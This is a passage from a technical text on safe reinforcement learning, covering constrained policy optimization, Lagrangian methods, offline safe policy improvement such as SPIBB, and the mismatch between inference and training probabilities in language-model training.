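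$$\max_{\pi'} L_{\pi_k}(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi') \le d, \quad D(\pi') \le \delta,$$

where $L^C$ is the surrogate built from the cost advantages. Each update thus has a step constraint and a cost constraint.

### How CPO computes an update

CPO linearizes the return and the cost. Let $b$ be the slope of the cost surrogate and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, which is negative if it complies. The simplified problem is to maximize $g^\top x$ subject to $c + b^\top x \le 0$ and $\tfrac12 x^\top F x \le \delta$. When some step satisfies both constraints with room to spare, the solution has the form

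$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier of the step constraint and $\nu$ that of the cost constraint. There are three cases:

- If the whole trust region complies with the cost limit, $\nu$ is zero and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step.
- If the cost limit cuts through the trust region, CPO computes both multipliers from a small convex problem. A positive $\nu$ turns the step away from costly behaviour.
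- If no step in the trust region complies, CPO ignores the reward and takes a full-length step that reduces the cost, $x = -\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top F^{-1}b)}\;F^{-1}b$.

A line search then shortens the step if necessary, as in TRPO. With $\delta = 0.01$, exact CPO updates would raise the robot's probability of taking the narrow aisle from 0.1 to about 0.145, then to 0.197, and then to 0.2, the maximum the cost limit allows.

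Recovery can take several updates because the trust region also limits the size of each recovery step. A robot that starts at $p = 0.4$ has twice the permitted number of collisions. Successive recovery steps lower $p$ to about 0.33, 0.27 and 0.21, and the policy still exceeds the limit after each one.

Achiam and colleagues bound the worst violation after an exact solution of the trust-region problem:

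$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. In their experiments $\delta$ was 0.01 and $\gamma$ was 0.995, so the permitted excess is about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon_C$. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound is therefore vacuous once $\varepsilon_C$ is above about 0.034. It also assumes exact cost estimates. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a different safety method, objects that bounds of this kind depend heavily on the size of the trust region and do not formally guarantee a safe update, even late in training.

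### CPO's experiments

The evidence for CPO is therefore mainly experimental. In the Circle task, a simulated agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. In the Gather task, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, for Circle only, a simple humanoid.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian training, which subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier after each update:

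$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays within it. CPO instead computes a new multiplier for every update. Both methods used the same trust region, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the multiplier is set.

CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all environments, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass tasks. Lagrangian training usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In the ant's Circle task, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, around update 350, and then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

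Fixed penalties were even harder to set. In the ant's Circle task, agents trained with a coefficient of 1 pursued the reward and incurred enormous costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 avoided the cost but never learned to earn reward.

In most tasks, these results include a safety margin because the algorithms limited the original cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Without the margin, CPO came close to satisfying the constraints. The margin offset nearly all of CPO's approximation error, so a designer who judges plain CPO by these learning curves would overestimate its precision.

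### Projecting back onto the limit

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the separate recovery step. Their method (PCPO) first takes a TRPO step $x_0$ that ignores the cost. If this step breaks the linearized limit, the method moves to the nearest point that satisfies it:

$$x = x_0 - \max\Big(0,\; \frac{b^\top x_0 + c}{b^\top M^{-1} b}\Big)\, M^{-1} b.$$

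The matrix $M$ determines what "nearest" means. Setting $M = F$ measures distance approximately by KL divergence, and setting $M$ to the identity matrix measures the Euclidean distance between parameter vectors.

Yang and colleagues prove that PCPO has the same worst-case bounds as CPO when the current policy already complies. When it does not, they replace $\delta$ in the bounds by $\delta + c^2/(2b^\top F^{-1}b)$, because the projection may leave the trust region. The possible damage therefore grows with the initial violation. For the robot at $p = 0.4$, one PCPO update lowers $p$ to 0.22, which almost removes the violation, but the KL divergence of this change is about 0.07, seven times the limit of 0.01. CPO keeps to the limit and takes several updates to remove the violation.

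Yang and colleagues tested PCPO against earlier methods on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks, running each method five times per task. On average, PCPO had less than a third of the earlier methods' violations and earned about 15% more reward. KL projection gave steadier rewards, while projection in parameter space complied more closely with the limit.

### Why the right multiplier exists

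Lagrangian training depends on whether a suitable penalty can recover the best constrained return. The Lagrangian is $J(\pi) - \lambda(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda$ is now the multiplier of the cost limit. For each $\lambda \ge 0$, its maximum over policies is at least the best constrained return, because the second term never lowers the value of a policy that meets the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. The duality gap is the difference between the minimized bound and the best constrained return.

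The duality gap is often positive in nonconvex problems, and the return is not a concave function of the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

The proof represents a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies. For any two policies with frequencies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and any $\mu$ between 0 and 1, there is a policy with frequencies $\mu\rho_1 + (1-\mu)\rho_2$, and its return and cost are the corresponding weighted averages. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then rules out a duality gap.

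For the robot, the Lagrangian is

$$10 + 10p - \lambda(0.5p - 0.1) = 10 + 0.1\lambda + (10 - 0.5\lambda)\,p.$$

Its maximum over $p$ is $20 - 0.4\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 20 and $10 + 0.1\lambda$ beyond that. This maximum is lowest at $\lambda = 20$, where it equals 12, the best permitted return. At this value, the multiplier also gives the rate at which the best permitted return rises as the designer loosens the limit, which is 20 units for each additional expected collision.

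For neural networks the duality gap need not be zero, but Paternain and colleagues show that it is small if the network can closely approximate every policy in every state. An error of $\epsilon$ in the action probabilities can change the visitation frequencies by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem also applies only to a single, known set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain dynamics where the gap is positive.

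### Why intermediate policies can still be unsafe

A zero gap means that the best values agree, but maximizing the Lagrangian can still yield a policy that violates the constraint. For any $\lambda$ below 20, the robot's best response is always to take the narrow aisle, which causes 0.5 expected collisions, five times the limit. For any $\lambda$ above 20, it is always to take the wide aisle. At exactly 20, every policy has the same score, so the objective does not favour $p = 0.2$. The ant behaved similarly, ignoring the cost at one coefficient and the reward at another.

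Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some constrained tasks, no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that an agent learns a solution. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. Choosing between the allowed moves with equal probability solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that an agent learns to do so.

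Updating the multiplier does not solve this problem, because the robot keeps switching between aisles. If it always adopts its best response, $\lambda$ rises by $0.4\alpha$ after each period on the narrow aisle and falls by $0.1\alpha$ after each period on the wide one. It hovers around 20, with one period on the narrow aisle for every four on the wide one. The average cost is then exactly 0.1, although no single policy in the sequence has that cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if the multiplier keeps changing while the agent acts, the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one and the reward comes close to the optimum. But they warn that one cannot stop at some update and deploy the current policy. They instead train a policy that takes the multiplier as an additional input, and keep updating the multiplier during deployment.

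This solution works for costs that average out, such as energy use. It works less well for collisions, because the agent meets the limit only on average, by alternating between exceeding it and staying under it.

A Lagrangian method can also violate the constraint for a long time early in training, while $\lambda$ is still small. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the robot soon learns to take the narrow aisle every time, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.01. Each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.004, so $\lambda$ takes 5,000 updates to reach 20, and throughout them the robot has five times the permitted number of collisions. A higher learning rate shortens this period but causes larger swings later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter, and says that physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training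 and deployment.

### Recent comparisons

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures how large these violations can be under three ways of updating the multiplier during PPO training on simulated driving tasks. The classical rule reacts only to the accumulated violation. PID control, a standard engineering technique, also reacts to the current violation and its rate of change. The proposed ADRC method also estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

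| Violation rate during training | CarButton | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Lagrangian | 90% | 47% |
| PID | 85% | 53% |
| ADRC | 50% | 21% |

Better control of the multiplier helps, but even the best method exceeded the limit half the time on one task. Another remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty term that grows with the violation. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), this term made the multiplier oscillate less and brought policies within the limit much sooner.

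CPO has this problem too. In the experiments in *SteinGate* (2026), CPO earned fairly high returns but spent long periods close to or above the cost limit. PCPO noticeably exceeded the limit at times, despite its good results in the original tests, and the Lagrangian methods stayed above it. *CSPO* (2026) attributes the weaknesses of trust-region methods to approximation errors and heavy computation, and those of Lagrangian methods to policies and multipliers that change at different speeds. It also describes a newer variant, C-TRPO, which changes the divergence so that the trust region contains only safe policies. In practice, such a method still has to estimate from samples which policies are safe.

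Each of these papers proposes its own method, and its comparisons favour that method. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) is a benchmark of practical planning problems from operations research, so its results are less likely to be biased towards any algorithm. The most stable results came from CPO, the related method FOCOPS, and TRPO combined with a learned multiplier. Often, no other algorithm beat the last of these on both reward and violations. Lagrangian methods that reuse data from earlier policies were less consistent. Limiting the size of each policy update and collecting fresh data may therefore matter more for compliance than the choice between a cost constraint and a cost penalty.

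## Improving on a baseline from a fixed set of data

The improvement theorems assume accurate advantages. An agent that keeps collecting data can correct its errors along the way, but a hospital or a factory often has only a fixed set of records from the policy already in use, and no safe way to try another. Some errors in the advantages then remain, and the most that an algorithm can promise is a probability:

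$$\Pr\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy that collected the data, and $\zeta$ is the permitted loss relative to that baseline. The aim is $\zeta = 0$, which means the new policy is no worse than the baseline, but many theorems guarantee this only for a positive $\zeta$. A confidence of 95% means little if $\zeta$ is larger than any loss that could occur, because every policy would then satisfy the guarantee.

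### Testing a candidate on held-out data

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, makes a new policy pass a statistical test before anyone uses it.

1. **Split the data.** One fifth of the recorded trajectories go into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. **Propose a policy.** The algorithm searches the training set for the policy with the highest estimated return among those it expects to pass the test.
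3. **Estimate its return.** For each test trajectory, the algorithm multiplies the observed return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the product of the importance ratios of all its actions. The average of these weighted returns $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return.
4. **Compute a lower confidence bound** on that return.
5. **Decide.** If the bound reaches the required performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

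The split prevents the common statistical error of testing many policies on the same data without correcting for it. If a test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability $\delta$, trying two policies can raise the probability of a wrong pass to $2\delta$, and a search may try thousands. The algorithm therefore uses the test set to evaluate only one candidate.

The most cautious version of the test caps each weighted return at a constant $c$. With $n$ test trajectories and a sample variance of $s^2$ for the capped values, the lower bound is

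$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min(X_i, c) \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The cap limits the influence of a few very large weights. It can only lower the average, because the weighted returns are never negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound. But the bound is loose for small data sets. With 40 test trajectories, $\delta = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, the last term alone subtracts 0.22 from a return that is at most 1.

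Thomas and colleagues also tried a t-test, which assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution, and a bootstrap, which estimates the distribution by resampling the data. Both give tighter bounds but may exceed the stated error rate, so the researchers call these versions "semi-safe".

The experiments used a small gridworld, advertising data from a large company, and Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. In Mountain Car, under the cautious test, the policy never changed with 50 trajectories but improved with 900. When the search was limited to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, 400 were enough. With 5,000 trajectories, all three tests led to an optimal policy. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ allowed errors in up to 5% of cases, but the algorithms wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car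 and never in the other two tasks.

In these experiments, the required performance was an estimate of the initial policy's return, and $\delta$ does not cover errors in that estimate. The confidence level also applies to each update separately, so the chance of at least one bad policy in $k$ updates can be as high as $k\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound reaches 1 after 20 updates, which leaves no guarantee for the whole sequence.

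### Why importance weights fail over long horizons

The method needs trajectories in which the baseline happened to act as the candidate would, and these become rare as episodes get longer. For the warehouse robot, raising the probability of the narrow aisle from 0.1 to 0.4 gives importance ratios of 4 for that aisle and 2/3 for the wide one. They average 1 under the baseline, and their average square is

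$$0.1 \times 4^2 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 2.$$

The choices on different trips are independent, so the average square of the product over $T$ trips is $2^T$ and the variance is $2^T - 1$. A smaller change, from 0.1 to 0.15, gives an average square of about 1.028 per trip. To estimate even the average weight, which we know to be 1, with a standard error of 0.1, we need 100 times as many runs as the variance.

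| Trips per run | Runs needed, 0.1 to 0.4 | Runs needed, 0.1 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 |
| 10 | 102,300 | 32 |
| 20 | 105 million | 73 |

A typical run of 20 trips goes through the narrow aisle twice, so its weight for the larger change is $4^2 \times (2/3)^{18} \approx 0.011$. The average weight is 1 only because a few runs have huge weights, and a small data set will probably contain none of them. The estimate is then usually far too low, and the algorithm rejects the candidate even if it is good. If the candidate stays close to the baseline, the variance still grows, but more slowly.

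### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Using a model of the environment avoids multiplying ratios along a trajectory. The simplest model estimates the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ as the share of recorded visits to $(s,a)$ that led there. Policy iteration can then find the best policy for the model. However, if the baseline took an action only once in some state and the outcome was lucky, the model gives that outcome probability 1.

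Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes address this problem in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than $N$ times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline. In each state, SPIBB gives the rest of the probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest value in the model. Suppose the baseline's probabilities for three actions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is rare in the data. The third keeps its 0.2, and the better of the other two gets 0.8.

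A lucky outcome after a rare action therefore can't make that action more likely, although it can still inflate the value of actions that lead to the state where the rare action was taken. Under this rule, the policy can change only in states with at least two well-recorded actions. If the robot's data contain too few trips through the narrow aisle, SPIBB returns the baseline exactly.

The theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy $\pi$ loses at most

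$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat J$ is the return in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the gain the model predicts. If the predicted gain is larger than the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem certifies a real improvement.

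An earlier theorem from the work on robust baseline regret requires enough data for every state-action pair. In SPIBB, the threshold $N$ is a setting of the algorithm, so SPIBB's theorem still applies when some pairs are missing from the data.

### The sample count the theorem demands

Laroche and colleagues' main test was a gridworld with 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so $V_{\max} = 1$. Their thresholds included 5 and 20. With $N = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 25.6, and the first term of $\zeta$ is

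$$\frac{4}{0.05}\sqrt{\frac{2}{20}\times 25.6} \approx 128.$$

The bound is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 1 in this task. The baseline's return is 0.4 and the optimal return is 0.6. Reducing the first term to 0.1, half the difference, would take about 33 million visits to each pair that the algorithm may change, more than a million times the threshold of 20.

The count is so large partly because the permitted loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and partly because the count grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The $2^{|S|}$ inside the logarithm allows for an action leading to any state, and it makes the count grow in proportion to the number of states.

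Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found the same gap on Wet Chicken, a 25-state task in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. They calculated that limiting the loss to 8, when the baseline's return is about 30, requires a threshold of 1,832,114, whereas the threshold that performed best in their experiments was 7.

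### How SPIBB performs with small thresholds

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each setting and reported both the average return and the average over the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary policy iteration on the estimated model improved on the gridworld baseline on average. However, it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with very large data sets, because the baseline very rarely took some actions. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight losses with low thresholds and only ten recorded trajectories. High-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe but remained further from the optimum.

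The closest alternative, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, matched SPIBB's average performance but was very sensitive to the penalty coefficient. It worked well at 0.003, but it behaved like ordinary policy iteration at 0.002, and at 0.004 the agent ignored the goal. Even with the best coefficient, some runs on small data sets were disastrous.

In random environments with 50 states, where the baseline was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms performed acceptably in their worst runs. Laroche and colleagues say the theory predicts the remaining losses. This is weak support for the theory, because at a threshold of 10 it is consistent with any possible loss.

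The theorem also assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a uniformly random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB still outperformed the other methods, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 trajectories.

For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a neural network and replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions. A standard deep learning agent did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs had the lowest possible score. The SPIBB version improved the average at every threshold of 1 or more, and improved the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover this version, so the evidence for its safety is experimental.

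### A faulty proof and its repair

SPIBB treats a pair seen $N-1$ times very differently from one seen $N$ times. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget. A policy may change any action's probability, but in every state it must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon,$$

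where $e(s,a)$ bounds the estimation error and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with $n(s,a)$ the number of visits. Changing the probability of a rare action uses up more of the budget.

The main safety proof assumed that the expected error bound at the next state-action pair is at most $\kappa$ times the bound at the current one, for some $\kappa < 1/\gamma$. The discounted errors at later steps are then bounded by a geometric series with ratio $\kappa\gamma < 1$, so their sum is finite.

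Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in a simple environment where a single action leads from the start to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. If the data contain $M$ visits to the start, each final state gets about $M/n$ visits, so its error bound is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the start's. With two final states, the bound is 1.41 times as large, but the assumption allows only 1.05 times when the discount factor is 0.95. In random environments like those in the original experiments, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption everywhere with a discount factor above 0.6.

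A second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues did not need this assumption, but Scholl and colleagues found a gap in its proof too. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent bounded quantities, but the proof used it on action values computed from the estimated model, which are not such averages.

The repair uses the average return $\hat Q(s,a)$ actually observed after each visit to a pair, to which the inequality does apply if the returns are independent. The new policy must stay within the error budget and must also have an expected $\hat Q$ at least as high as the baseline's in every state. By the performance difference identity, the gain is a discounted sum over the new policy's states of

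$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi_b}(s,a).$$

The added requirement makes each term nonnegative when $\hat Q$ replaces $Q^{\pi_b}$. The budget limits the error from this replacement to $\epsilon G_{\max}$ per state, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest absolute return. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired algorithm on Wet Chicken with $\epsilon = 0.01$, which limits the loss to 8. The baseline's return was 29.5, so the guaranteed return was 21.5, barely above a random policy's 20.7. After a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error bound that accounts for the variance of the returns. The best possible return is 43.1. The guarantee held in every run, which suggests that it is too loose. The independence condition is also questionable,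 because successive returns in one long recording overlap.

A method without a strict guarantee did better. It estimates the variance of each action value, ignoring correlations between the estimates and assuming they are normally distributed. With a million steps, its worst runs averaged 38.0, just above its calculated lower bound of 37.6. Its assumptions are plausible but inexact, like those of the t-test and the bootstrap, and they gave a much more informative bound than the strict theorem.

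### Tighter bounds

In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) removed the factor $2^{|S|}$ without changing the SPIBB algorithm. Their proof replaces an action that can lead to many states with a chain of two-way choices: go to the first state or not, then to the second or not, and so on. Every outcome keeps the same probability. The added steps create at most $|S|^2|A|$ states in total, and the logarithm becomes $\ln(8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta)$. The required sample count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. Even with a further refinement, an environment with 100 states needs over 10 million samples per state-action pair for a permitted loss of 0.1.

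In their experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues therefore started from a practical SPIBB threshold, computed the maximum loss it allows, and found the lower threshold at which their own bound allows the same loss. On the gridworld, the policy began to improve with about half as much data, but the guarantee that both thresholds share is far too weak to be useful.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, restrict where the policy may change. An action qualifies if the data contain at least $N$ visits to it in that state and its average observed return is at least the state's average. States with a qualifying action are decision points. Everywhere else, the new policy defers to whoever or whatever made the decisions before. The permitted loss is

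$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C(N)}{\delta}},$$

where $C(N)$ is the number of pairs with at least $N$ visits. States that the baseline rarely enters do not weaken the bound. For the 25-state gridworld, with $\delta = 0.05$ and all 100 pairs well visited, the three bounds compare as follows. The SPIBB figures leave out the predicted gain.

| Bound | Permitted loss at 20 visits | Visits per pair for a loss of 0.1 |
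|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 128 | 33 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, two-way choices | 96 | 18 million |
| Sharma and colleagues, decision points | 12 | 304,000 |

Decision points reduce the requirement by a factor of about 100, but at the thresholds people actually use the bound is still vacuous.

Another advantage of deferring is that the algorithm does not need to know the baseline's action probabilities. SPIBB has to copy them, and nobody can write down a doctor's probabilities for each treatment. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends SPIBB by estimating the baseline's probabilities from the data. But in Sharma and colleagues' gridworld, SPIBB's worst runs were noticeably worse with an estimated baseline.

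Knowledge of the environment's structure can also reduce the data needed. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the records of state-action pairs that must share the same probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on any icy square. They also discard actions whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst. Each technique cut the data needed by about two orders of magnitude on some tasks. But pooling also spreads mistakes, since one bad estimate affects many pairs, and the worst runs sometimes fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that all losses stayed within the permitted amount, but that amount was about 2,895 in a taxi task and 19 to 41 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors.

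The need for large amounts of data remains a basic obstacle in recent work. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data required for each state-action pair as substantial. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) notes that existing guarantees mostly cover fixed datasets and problems small enough to represent in a table.

### Is the guarantee bought by barely changing the policy?

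A policy identical to the baseline meets the definition of safety, and strict versions of these methods often return a policy close to the baseline. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because, at the required threshold, it would always return the baseline unless the data set held far more than 10 million observations. The repaired soft method doesn't allow much more change. With 10,000 visits to each of two actions, 99% confidence and $\epsilon = 0.01$, its budget lets it move only about 11% of the probability from one action to the other. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, Sharma and colleagues' algorithm deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time.

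A few changes can still bring a large gain if the baseline's mistakes are concentrated. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the baseline acted optimally except in a few states, where it usually chose the worst action, so correcting those states was enough. On the patient records, only their method had a higher estimated return than the doctors'. That estimate comes from old records, since nobody treated patients with the new policy. A short list of changes is also practical for a physician to review.

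High-confidence policy improvement is also evidence against this criticism, at least for short episodes with plenty of data. Its test does not limit how far a candidate policy may differ from the baseline, and in Mountain Car it accepted optimal policies. When the method finds no acceptable candidate, the user keeps the baseline and misses only a possible improvement.

The criticism therefore applies to SPIBB's theorem but not to SPIBB as people use it. With a threshold of 10, the algorithm changes the policy considerably and usually improves it, but the theorem then gives no guarantee, and the evidence for safety comes from experiments. A fair comparison should report how often a method improves on the baseline as well as how often it does harm. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both rates when comparing high-confidence policy improvement with a method that can decline to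 choose an action and use the baseline's choice instead. That method kept its error rate at or below 5% in more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data.

### What the confidence level leaves out

All these guarantees assume that the environment does not change between collecting the data and running the new policy. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if it does, and that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. They add that the error from assuming a normal distribution may be minor compared with that from assuming a fixed environment.

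Laroche and colleagues varied the noise in the helicopter task, but they collected new data at each noise level, so the data still matched the environment in which the policy ran.

The value $\delta$ accounts only for chance in which trajectories the baseline recorded. Suppose the robot's records correctly show that the narrow aisle gives a reward of 2 and the wide one a reward of 1. With enough records, the designer can be as close to 100% confident as they like that taking the narrow aisle more often is an improvement. If a new shelf then slows travel through the narrow aisle and cuts its reward to 0.5, the baseline's expected return becomes 9.5 and the new policy's becomes 8. More records from before the shelf arrived would only have raised the designer's confidence in the policy that is now worse.

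## When the data come from a slightly different policy: training language models

The improvement theorems compare a new policy with the policy that collected the data. In language-model training, the policy that collects the data differs slightly from the one being updated, even if the model generates fresh responses in every round. This is because the software that generates the responses and the software that computes the updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, despite using identical weights. These differences add up over a response of several thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time).

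Here a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. A common task is a mathematics problem with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the mismatch to rounding, expert routing and delay.

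Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Programs built for fast text generation, such as vLLM, add numbers in a different order from training programs and often store intermediate values at lower precision.

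In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can cause a large difference in a token's probability. A router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and if two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one it picks. Li and colleagues give an example where a token has probability 0.9 in the generating software and 0.001 in the training software. They put the importance ratio at about 900, but they define it with the training probability in the numerator, which makes it about 1/900. The ratio would be 900 if the two probabilities were swapped.

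In large systems where many machines generate responses while another updates the weights, the weights have changed by the time a response reaches the trainer. Many systems also use each batch for several updates, as PPO does.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find that the mismatch acts like a random shift in a token's log-odds, whose size hardly depends on how probable the token is. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a probability of 0.01 by about 1.64 but a probability of 0.9 by only 1.04. Importance ratios are therefore much noisier for rare tokens. Yu and colleagues cap the shift instead of the ratio, which allows larger ratios for rare tokens than for likely ones. The cap limits the variance of the correction but adds some bias.

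The mismatch also raises the question of which policy should improve. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) distinguishes the training policy, which the trainer computes, from the inference policy, which generates the responses and is later deployed to users. A guarantee about the new training policy may not hold for the new inference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, their expected returns can differ by as much as the total variation distance between their distributions over whole responses.

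### The surrogate for a single final reward

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the responses, $\pi$ the policy under comparison, and $\rho_t$ the importance ratio of token $t$. For a response of $T$ tokens with one undiscounted reward $R$, the exact gain is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\Big(\prod_{t=1}^T \rho_t - 1\Big)\Big].$$

The product is too noisy to use over thousands of tokens. The surrogate replaces it with a sum:

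$$L_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^T (\rho_t - 1)\Big].$$

For two tokens,

$$\rho_1\rho_2 - 1 = (\rho_1 - 1) + (\rho_2 - 1) + (\rho_1 - 1)(\rho_2 - 1),$$

and the surrogate drops the last term. In the earlier two-state example, the two remaining terms give the surrogate's gain of 0.04, and the dropped term is the missing $-0.45$. For longer responses, Qi and colleagues show that the error is

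$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^T(\rho_t-1)\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j - 1\Big)\Big].$$

Each term multiplies a change at one token by the combined change at all later tokens.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a learned value function. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each response. It uses this difference as the advantage for every token in that response.

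### Why the error bound grows with the square of the length

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any state, which Li and colleagues call a context. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reasoning behind the earlier bounds limits the new policy's expected advantage in any context to $2\epsilon$ and the shift in contexts before token $t$ to $(t-1)\epsilon$. The error at token $t$ is at most twice the product of these two limits, and summing over the response gives the same penalty as the undiscounted bound applied earlier to the two-state example:

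$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 4\epsilon^2 (t-1) = 2T(T-1)\,\epsilon^2.$$

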